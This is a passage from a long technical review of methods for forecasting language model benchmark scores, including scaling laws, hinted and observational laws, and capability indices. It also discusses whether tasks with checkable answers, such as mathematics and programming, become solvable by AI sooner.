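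The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points, and the largest, on the GSM8K mathematics problems, was 5.6. Another version of the law has separate terms for model size and training data, for use when the number of tokens per parameter varies. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

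These results conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than the titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed S-shaped rises as a kind of unpredictable jump. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, used a single training method and left out of each fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They also tested only 12 tasks, all popular benchmarks, so their law could hold on all 12 even if most of the 46 tasks Lourie and colleagues studied are hard to predict.

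The two studies agree that training data matters. When Krajewski and colleagues retrained their models on C4 alone, the same formula fitted eight benchmarks well, but with new constants. On mathematics and code, the new models scored no better than chance at any size tested. A developer using the old constants would have forecast mathematical ability that the C4 models did not show.

Researchers disagree about whether to predict the loss at all. In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found an average error of 1.5 points for their direct law and more than 4 points for two versions of the two-step method, which they blame on errors building up from one step to the next. Bhagia and colleagues found instead that predicting accuracy in one step did worse, with average errors of over 30 points. But they fitted a formula with seven constants to only 16 finished models, while the direct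 law has two constants and was fitted to many more runs. A direct forecast seems to work when the formula is simple and small runs are plentiful. The two-step method can work with fewer models because every checkpoint of every model helps to fit the second step.

### Learning the curve from other training runs

If tasks follow many different curves, a forecaster could train a neural network to learn their shapes instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained such a network, NeuNeu, on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 corpora. NeuNeu takes a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text, and predicts a range of likely accuracies later in the same run.

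NeuNeu forecast the rest of each new training run from the first 20%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss to accuracy, even though the curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu also did better than the curves on tasks absent from its training and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, though it was trained on models with 1 billion or fewer. Its prediction ranges were fairly well calibrated, with 77.6% of the real scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

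About 90% of the improvement came from using a learned network that took each model's early scores as input, and the rest came from the individual token probabilities. The logistic curves did not use those early scores, and the team fitted one curve per task to runs on many different corpora. A curve fitted to a single model family, as in Bhagia and colleagues' work, would have been a stronger baseline.

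The method is also more useful for deciding whether to continue a training run than whether to start one. Given the first fifth of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. So far it has only forecast scores on classification tasks, in which a model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

### When every small model scores near zero

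None of these methods works well if the small models cannot do the task at all. If five models each score 1%, a curve that stays flat fits their scores about as well as one that is about to rise. Researchers have looked for ways to measure differences between such models without replacing accuracy with a different score.

The most direct way to predict a large model's score from small models is to give the small models more attempts at each question. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model attempt a question until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. A model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt has an estimated success rate of 0.02%, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test. They fitted the success rates with the formula exp(−*c*/*N*ᵃ), where *N* is model size. If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed,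 computation grows with the square of model size, so this formula gives the same curve as Krajewski and colleagues' direct law.

Researchers used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of the programming problems in HumanEval. It solved 5.990%. Part of that precision must be luck, since they predicted 4.40% for a second model of the same size, which solved 4.28%. On a test of guessing films from emojis, the forecast was about a fifth too high. The predictions also extrapolated only a short way, because the large model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest small one.

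The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing soon succeeds, and it takes a lot of computation when success is rare. Some tasks also improve faster than the formula predicts. On five of eight tasks that involved picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, progress accelerated as models grew. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models switch to a better internal method for these tasks. If so, extrapolating from small models that still use the old method would give too low a forecast.

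A second approach is to train the small models on the task. Practice questions had greatly lowered the scale at which MMLU scores began to rise, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this effect into a forecasting method:

1. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that could not yet do a task.
2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of practice data and found the pretraining loss at which accuracy began to rise for each amount.
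3. They fitted a curve to show how that turning point moved as the practice data shrank.
4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the turning point for a model with no practice.

Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters then showed where the actual turning points were. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the correct loss. That is a wide margin, since the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a difference of only about 0.06 between a 3-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on a trillion tokens. Many of the forecasts were considerably closer than 0.1. The method could forecast ahead by a factor of about 4 in compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about 2 on the other two benchmarks.

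Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Their method predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

### Giving small models a hint

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the task easier instead. They give each model a controllable amount of help, measure how its accuracy changes, and work out how a larger model would do with no help. The amount of help is the hint level, *H*, and *H* = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

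- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution. At *H* = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it. The team rewords the solution so that it never states the final answer.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with some of the words hidden at random. At *H* = 0.3, the model can read 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose every token. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score called a logit. The team adds *H* times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, so a higher *H* gives the teacher more influence.

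With each kind of hint, accuracy rose smoothly with *H*, even for models that scored near zero without help. More help had much the same effect as more training computation. The team therefore used one formula for both:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

*C* is the base-10 logarithm of training FLOPs, and σ is the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. *F* is the score of a model that cannot do the task, *A* is the highest score the curve can reach, and *L* is the curve's lower end. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is the exchange rate between hints and computation.

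As an invented example, let *F* be 2%, *L* be 0, *A* be 100%, β₁ be 1.5, β₂ be 6 and β₃ be −36. Raising *H* by 0.5, or half a solution, then adds 3 to the sum inside the curve. Using 100 times as much computation, which raises *C* by 2, has the same effect.

| Training FLOPs | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 18% | 82% |
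| 10²² (forecast) | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 18% | 82% | 99% |

A forecaster who tested only the first three models without hints would see 2% every time. By testing the same models with hints, the forecaster can estimate both the slope of the curve and how much extra training compute would help as much as a given hint. The model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs scores 18% when it sees half the solution, so one trained with 100 times the compute, 10²³ FLOPs, should score 18% without hints.

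The main test used Delphi, an open family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest model scored 25.9%. The team fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, using logit mixing and a teacher that could see the solutions. The forecast for the largest model, which was trained with 1,000 times as much computation as the largest of these, was within 3 points of its actual score. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs to the fit reduced that error only to 12 points.

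This is the most impressive forecast of its kind, but it depended on repeated training runs. The team averaged results from three models with different random seeds at each level of computation below the largest. Forecasts from nine sets of small models had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when the team used only the original models, mostly one per level. Chance differences between runs can evidently distort the hinted scores as well as the unaided ones.

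Truncation and masking don't require a teacher, but they work less well on very weak models. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs got at most 12% right even after reading an entire solution, apparently because they could make little use of it. In extrapolations of more than a factor of ten, one method's forecasts were much too low and the other's were much too high, and the team averaged the two.

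They applied this average to four other families, from the Qwen and Gemma series, on two harder tests: AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Across all the families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the ordinary curve was often a very weak baseline. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, it predicted a score of nearly 100% for the largest. That model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding absurd forecasts that a cautious forecaster would have rejected anyway.

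The main results also exclude any family whose models all scored zero, because predicting zero would have been trivial. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which families those are, and would want to know how often the method predicts an ability that never appears.

A more basic limitation of hints is that each problem must already have a good solution, so the method can forecast when a model will solve known competition problems, but not when it will prove an open conjecture. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve, since new problems must be too hard for current models but still have verified solutions. They suggest extending the method to longer tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tested this.

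### One data recipe for the whole family

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that the large model has the same data mixture as the small ones. The small models in the OLMo ladder used the same mixture as the target models, and all the Delphi models follow one recipe. The Qwen and Gemma families were not designed as scaling experiments, so some of the forecast errors for them may come from differences in training. These differences are much larger in fits across unrelated public models.

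The prediction depends on the training data. Hu and colleagues had to fit separate curves for their two HumanEval models, the better one trained on code alone and the other on code mixed with general text. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data. Using the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that the second version would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss, and so earlier in training. They could make this prediction only by fine-tuning and testing models from both versions, not by examining the two corpora.

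*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* is a partial exception. Its model, NeuNeu, was trained on runs from many corpora and made good forecasts for a corpus that was not in its training data. But it needed the first fifth of the new run as input, and by then the effect of the data was already visible in the scores.

A developer can meet this requirement by training another ladder of small models on each new data mixture. The OLMo ladder took about 1% as much compute as the models it predicted. Comparing mixtures can take even less if the developer only needs to know which is better. An outsider who knows that a new corpus has twice as much mathematics, but cannot train models on it, cannot use that fact in any of these formulas.

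## What can the scores of existing models predict?

The published scores of existing models can predict how well a model will do on a new task, often more accurately than the amount of computation used to train it can. This method requires no training runs or knowledge of the training data, so people other than the developer can use it. However, it doesn't show what would happen if the developer changed the data. It works best for a model that already exists, because the prediction uses that model's scores on other benchmarks.

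### From a table of scores to a forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of public models instead of training their own. Their method has four steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each of 77 models, from 21 families, and a column for each of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.
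2. They reduced the eight columns to three using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on.
3. They compared these component scores with training computation within each family. The first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of FLOPs, which explained over 90% of its variation.
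4. For a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the component scores into accuracy.

The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmark scores and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variation.

For a model in family *f* trained with *C* FLOPs, the method assumes that

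$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

*S* is the list of component scores, θ and ν are constants for the family, and β and α are constants for the task. Because β and α are the same for every family, a forecaster can put models from all 21 families on one curve. A single family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep rise.

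In an invented example with one component, families A and B each have a small, a medium and a large model. The component score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in FLOPs in both families, and B scores 10 points higher than A at the same number of FLOPs.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Component score | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 10²¹ | 30 | 0.7% |
| A, medium | 10²² | 40 | 5% |
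| B, small | 10²¹ | 40 | 5% |
| B, medium | 10²² | 50 | 27% |
| A, large | 10²³ | 50 | 27% (predicted) |
| B, large | 10²³ | 60 | 73% (predicted) |

The curve σ((*S* − 55)/5) fits the four smaller models and gives the predictions for the two large ones. A curve based on FLOPs alone would predict about 50% for both large models, which is too high for A and too low for B. The table can also be used to convert computation in one family to computation in the other, since B's medium model is as capable as an A model with ten times the computation. Ruan and colleagues express all their results this way, as the number of FLOPs that a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model.

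### Tests on sudden jumps and agents

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted the curve, as usual, to the 47 models with no more training computation than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of the other 30. For three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, many models below that cutoff already scored almost perfectly, so they lowered it to a quarter. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmark table for these two tasks because its problems involve similar arithmetic.

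On all four tasks, accuracy followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the weaker models' scores predicted where it would rise. Predictions from training FLOPs had much larger errors, and predictions from model size were even worse. On another task, which involves the International Phonetic Alphabet, the method predicted that accuracy would rise but did not match the actual curve, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

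The fitted formulas were also published in May 2024 and later tested on 20 models released after that. The predictions for the four emergent tasks were largely accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model used in the fit. Predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were less accurate, but still better than predictions based on FLOPs.

In another test, they predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take a series of actions. They held out the top tenth of models on each benchmark, and the method accurately predicted their scores from models that scored at least 10 points lower. HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions, which suggests that programming ability matters for acting as an agent. Developers had not disclosed the training computation of GPT-4 or Claude 2, so a forecast based on FLOPs would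 have been impossible. But the held-out group contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

In all these tests, the team calculated the held-out models' component scores from those models' own benchmark results. For example, they predicted GPT-4's score as an agent partly from its 86% accuracy on MMLU. Such predictions are useful for someone who has a new model and wants to know what else it can do. To forecast accuracy before training, a developer would also have to predict the component scores from earlier models in the same family, and any error in those scores would carry over into the forecast.

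The method also works only if some models can already do a little of the task. For harder benchmarks, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, Ruan and colleagues had to include larger models in the fit because too few small ones scored above chance. But a forecaster doesn't need to test every public model. For predictions of how much GSM8K scores improve when models write out their reasoning, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

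### How training data affect the family constants

The method requires no information about the training data because the family constants θ and ν absorb its effects. A developer whose corpus contains better mathematics can train models that reach a higher component score with the same computation. A better model design or a better balance between model size and training tokens also raises the score, and the constants do not separate these causes.

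The models that Ruan and colleagues collected show how much computation leaves unexplained. The first five in this table took similar amounts.

| Model | Training FLOPs | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 7.1 × 10²² | 27% | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 2B | 7.2 × 10²² | 42% | 72% | 23% |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 48% | 81% | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 44% | 78% | 13% |
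| StarCoder 15.5B | 9.3 × 10²² | 32% | 47% | 34% |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 58% | 75% | 49% |

StarCoder, a model built for programming, writes code much better than the other four but is far worse at choosing a sensible continuation in HellaSwag. The obvious explanation is the content of its training data. OPT's low MMLU score is harder to interpret because OPT was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, compared with about 77 for LLaMA 13B.

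Phi-2 outscores Llama 2 7B on MMLU and HumanEval with about a quarter of the training computation. Its developers used synthetic training data, and Ruan and colleagues point out that the FLOP count excludes the computation used to generate such data. Phi-2's average score also doesn't reflect its weakness on XWinograd, a two-option test in several languages. It gets 53% right, hardly better than guessing, while Llama 2 7B gets 75%. A forecaster who knew only that Phi-2 was unusually efficient might expect it to do well in other languages too.

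Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws mainly apply to what people do with a model after pretraining, not to choices about pretraining itself. The laws also don't account for leaked test questions. Training on questions like those in a benchmark, which raised the MMLU and GSM8K scores of newer models, would look like greater efficiency under these laws. A developer with a new data mixture can't know the family constants until there are models to test.

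### Finding useful data from models' losses

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, worked backwards from benchmark scores to training data. They could not see what most public models had been trained on, so they measured how well each model predicted text from different websites. A model that predicts legal pages well was probably trained on similar text, although it may just be a better model overall.

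They measured the losses of 90 models on 9,841 websites, per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers were comparable. For each website, they compared every pair of models. If the model with the better benchmark score had a lower loss, the website's rating went up, and if it had a higher loss, the rating went down. The size of the change depended on how far apart the two models were in the ranking by loss. To build a training set, they took all the text from the highest-rated website, then the next, until they had enough tokens. Finally, they trained a simple program to recognise similar pages elsewhere.

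Correlations between public models' losses and their benchmark scores do not reveal how a data mixture changes those losses, because the models' mixtures are unknown. Thrush and colleagues avoid this problem with a mathematical argument. Suppose a benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of losses, with a weight of 0.75 on one website and 0.25 on another. If a developer trains on those websites in the same proportions, the average training loss equals that weighted sum, so training directly reduces it. The argument assumes that the score depends on these losses and is not merely correlated with them, so it needs testing with training runs.

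The first such test used models with 160 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens, to rank several selection methods on eight benchmarks. The new method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for a leading hand-designed filter that kept only English. The same filter did slightly better than the new method, at 1.38, when people matched the language of the data to each benchmark by hand. For the English benchmarks, the new method selected about 99% English text from a collection that was 63% English, without anyone specifying a language.

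The researchers then announced a larger test before running it, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and scores averaged across 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the hand-designed filter when selecting from unfiltered web text, and its advantage grew with model size. It brought no benefit when selecting from text that was already heavily filtered. The websites in that collection all had similar correlations with the benchmark score, from 0.23 to 0.33, so the correlations gave little basis for choosing among them.

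The website ratings added little to the prediction of existing models' scores. A model's average loss over all the websites explained 86% of the variation in ARC-Easy results among models left out of the fit, and weighting the websites raised this only to 89%. On PIQA, weighting raised it from 86% to 90%. The losses therefore seem to predict mostly general quality, not knowledge of particular subjects. Yet the small part that general quality didn't explain was enough to select better training data. The predictions were less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as code, many languages or text written by GPT-4, but remained accurate for models with unusual designs.

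### Averages and single tasks

The average score over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on any one of them. A common method relates a benchmark score directly to the logarithm of training computation, and Owen found in 2024 that an S-shaped curve described this relation most accurately. Ruan and colleagues used training computation to predict the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The predictions were reasonable, although training computation had predicted scores on the individual emergent tasks poorly. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging removes much of the noise.

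*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis, reports results for single tasks, covering 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. An S-shaped curve based on the number of parameters explained 52% of the variation in scores on Ruin Names, the most predictable task, but only 12% on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Ruan and colleagues, because the number of parameters does not reflect how much text a model was trained on.

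Averaging over tasks removes only part of the forecast error, because the errors on different tasks tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a forecast for one task is typically wrong by 15 points. If the errors on 19 tasks were independent, the forecast of the average score would typically be wrong by only 3.4 points. But Kearns found that a model that does better than its size predicts on one task usually does so on others, with an average correlation of 0.48. With that correlation, the forecast of the average would still be wrong by about 10.7 points. Averaging also doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular task.

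### Is the general component just model size?

Kearns argues that the first component in Ruan and colleagues' method is largely a proxy for model size. In the data from Kearns's thesis, this component accounted for at least 73% of the variation in scores, and parameter count explained about 53% of the component's variation in a typical fit. Kearns also objects that principal component analysis has no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark, such as confusion over the format of its questions, so it treats them as differences in ability. This could make predictions for new tasks worse.

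The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities and each benchmark has its own error. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task and tested it on the highest 20%. On a logarithmic scale of the odds of a correct answer, the average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' approach and 3.56 for model size alone.

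The evidence that the new model predicts better is weak. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference came from a single task about sequences of events. Both methods predicted much better than size alone, so even if the first component partly reflects size, the component scores contain a lot of other useful information.

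The results also don show that the general component is mainly size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Models of equal size therefore differ in general ability, perhaps because some were trained on more or better text. The abilities in the structured model also correlate with size, and parameter count explains 38% to 55% of the variation in the three largest.

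### Why scores rise together

The research group Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all 41 benchmarks in the index, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several. An S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts an index value into an expected score. The scale has no maximum; Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Forecasters use the index to predict when models will reach a given level.

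A single number per model describes most of the scores well. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model that is good at one kind of task is therefore usually good at quite different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that this single number doesn't explain, and names the main pattern in it after Anthropic's Claude models.

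The agreement has at least two possible explanations, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Companies may work on many domains separately, for instance by buying training data for each, so every new model improves in all of them. Or there may be a general ability that raises performance everywhere, somewhat like general intelligence in people. The difference matters for forecasting from data because a domain for which nobody buys data would fall behind under the first explanation but improve along with the rest under the second.

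Some evidence suggests that models have a general ability. They have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also do nearly as well at rebuilding large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. However, both tasks have answers that are easy to check, and Epoch AI is less sure how far abilities extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

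### How much is left for domain data to explain?

A rough calculation from Epoch AI's correlations suggests that a benchmark's category explains about a tenth of the variation in scores. The calculation assumes that scores depend on general ability, ability in the benchmark's category and factors specific to the benchmark, and that the weight of each is the same for every benchmark. Benchmarks in different categories then share only general ability, so the correlation between them gives its share of the variation, 68%. Benchmarks in the same category also share ability in that category, which accounts for another 11%. The remaining 21% is specific to each benchmark and includes chance errors.

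The domain's share of the variation in scores depends heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with few results spread over many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost every task. Suppose that general ability varies by 20 points among all models and domain ability by 8. Variation is measured in squares, so general ability accounts for 400 out of 464, or 86%. Among the current leading models, general ability might vary by only 5 points. If domain ability still varied by 8, general ability would then account for 25 out of 89, or 28%.

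Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. Ruan and colleagues included StarCoder and other code models in their table of scores, which may be why programming appeared as a separate component. Programming might have been less distinct in a table of only general chatbots.

Domain data can have a large effect even when domains account for only a small share of the variation in scores. If every developer adds mathematics, code and science at about the same rate, scores in all three rise together and the analysis attributes the improvement to general ability. The effect of one domain's data is visible only when its share of the training data changes while the shares of the other domains stay fixed, which rarely happens among public models. When Mizrahi and colleagues varied the data but kept model size and the number of tokens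 the same, MMLU scores ranged from near chance to 53%.

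## Do tasks with checkable answers fall sooner?

Tasks with checkable answers probably do become solvable sooner. In 2026, language models did best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, and less well on work that people have to judge. But both fields also have plentiful training data, and developers have put a lot of effort into them, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from having checkable answers.

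### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei, who also led the 2022 study of emergent abilities, lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
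4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

A sudoku has the first four properties. Most benchmarks lack the fifth, but Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. An essay is much harder to verify, because checking every statement in it can take longer than writing it. A new diet is harder still, because proposing one takes a minute but testing its benefits would take years.

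How easy a task is to verify also depends on whether someone is willing to prepare a way to check it. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of tests can check a program that would be tedious to read.

Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model's practice environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Wei's list does not mention resetting. For example, the final price in a negotiation is easy to check, but a negotiator cannot go back and try a different opening on the same client.

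Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so the "law" is a rule of thumb. The version that says AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify is nearly impossible to refute, because a failure might just mean that the task needs more time. Wei also makes a firmer prediction, that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years.

### How a checker produces training data

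A model that learns by imitation needs somebody to write the examples, but a model can produce its own when a checker is available. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and a model that solves each one 5% of the time. If the model makes 64 attempts at every problem, about 32,000 of the 640,000 attempts will be right. The developer can use the checker to find these, use them to improve the model through reinforcement learning, and then repeat the process.

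If each check takes one second, 100 processors can do all the checking in under two hours. An expert who needed 20 minutes per attempt would take more than a century of full-time work to do the same checks. The model also has to succeed occasionally at the start, because it learns nothing if the checker rejects every attempt.

Small errors in the check matter most on hard problems. This table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones.

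| Chance that an attempt is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32,000 | 6,080 | 16% |
| 1% | 6,400 | 6,336 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 640 | 6,394 | 91% |

The same checker that works tolerably well on the easier problems would mostly reward mistakes on the hardest ones.

A checker is also useful after training, for picking the best of many attempts. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions this way. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, so the system can keep improving its best one. The method doesn't have to work on other problems, because the goal is only to solve this one.

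### Separating the data from the checks

A forecaster needs tasks that have training data or checkable answers, but not both, to tell which matters more. The placement of tasks in this table is approximate.

| | Strong automatic check | Weak or slow check |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human data** | Programming, competition mathematics | Translation, essay writing |
| **Little human data** | Go learned by self-play, unfamiliar puzzles | Designing a new kind of test, choosing a research direction |

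Models have done very well on tasks with both. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security benchmark.

Translation and essay writing show that a model can become useful at a task without a good automatic check. Liu and colleagues found that models learn to translate single words during pretraining alone. A 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues rated writers' tasks as among the most exposed to language models. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, which provides some check, but most of the ability seems to come from human text.

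In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human examples by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Learning from checkable results can therefore take a system past the best human players, which imitation alone is unlikely to do.

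But Go is a poor guide to most work. A computer can simulate the game exactly, and AlphaGo Zero was not a language model. A closer comparison is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that players must work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. People have probably written little about each puzzle, but a program can check whether a player has solved it, and a developer can generate similar puzzles for practice.

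So neither plentiful data nor a strong check is always necessary. But the table cannot show which matters more for programming, because the tasks in the other cells differ from programming in many other ways. Tasks with neither are the hardest to study, because without a good check it is hard to measure how well a model is doing.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem has no published answer for a model to memorise, so solving one requires more than recall. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

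Lists of famous successes don't show how often models fail. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave the cost of ten proofs, under $2,000 each, but not the number of problems on which it had spent the same amount without solving them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a success rate for a later, larger release. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 6% of the 4,000.

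In February 2026, mathematicians also tested models on the First Proof challenge, a set of ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved over half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Even if the training data didn't include the answers, it certainly included a great deal of mathematics that used similar methods.

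Research mathematics is not always easy to check, either. Thirty mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade the proofs from a later round of First Proof (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of publication.

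Counterexamples do not appear to be unusually common among AI results in mathematics, which goes against a simple reading of the verifier's law. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a conjecture, and it is often easier to check than a general proof. If ease of checking decided which problems were solved first, AI should have produced more of them. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

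The early publicity may have given a different impression, because the first major result was a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The later figures suggest that training on checkable problems has produced a more general skill at proof that doesn't depend on how easy each new answer is to check. They are weak evidence about the cause, because nobody knows how many of the remaining problems have counterexamples.

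None of these counts can separate the effect of training data from the effect of checkable answers, because they don't include a subject with as much written material as mathematics but no proofs. djbinder's ranking could provide a partial test, since mathematicians mention some problems far more than others but hold them all to the same standard of proof. If models solved obscure problems as often as famous ones, the amount of text about a problem would seem to matter little. But people also try harder to solve famous problems, so the comparison would have to account for the number of attempts.

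### The role of developers' choices

Developers choose which checkable tasks to train on, which further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that correctness is easy to verify in both fields and that developers explicitly targeted them. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems, even though a program can score the answers. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's setup, in which models have no access to external tools.

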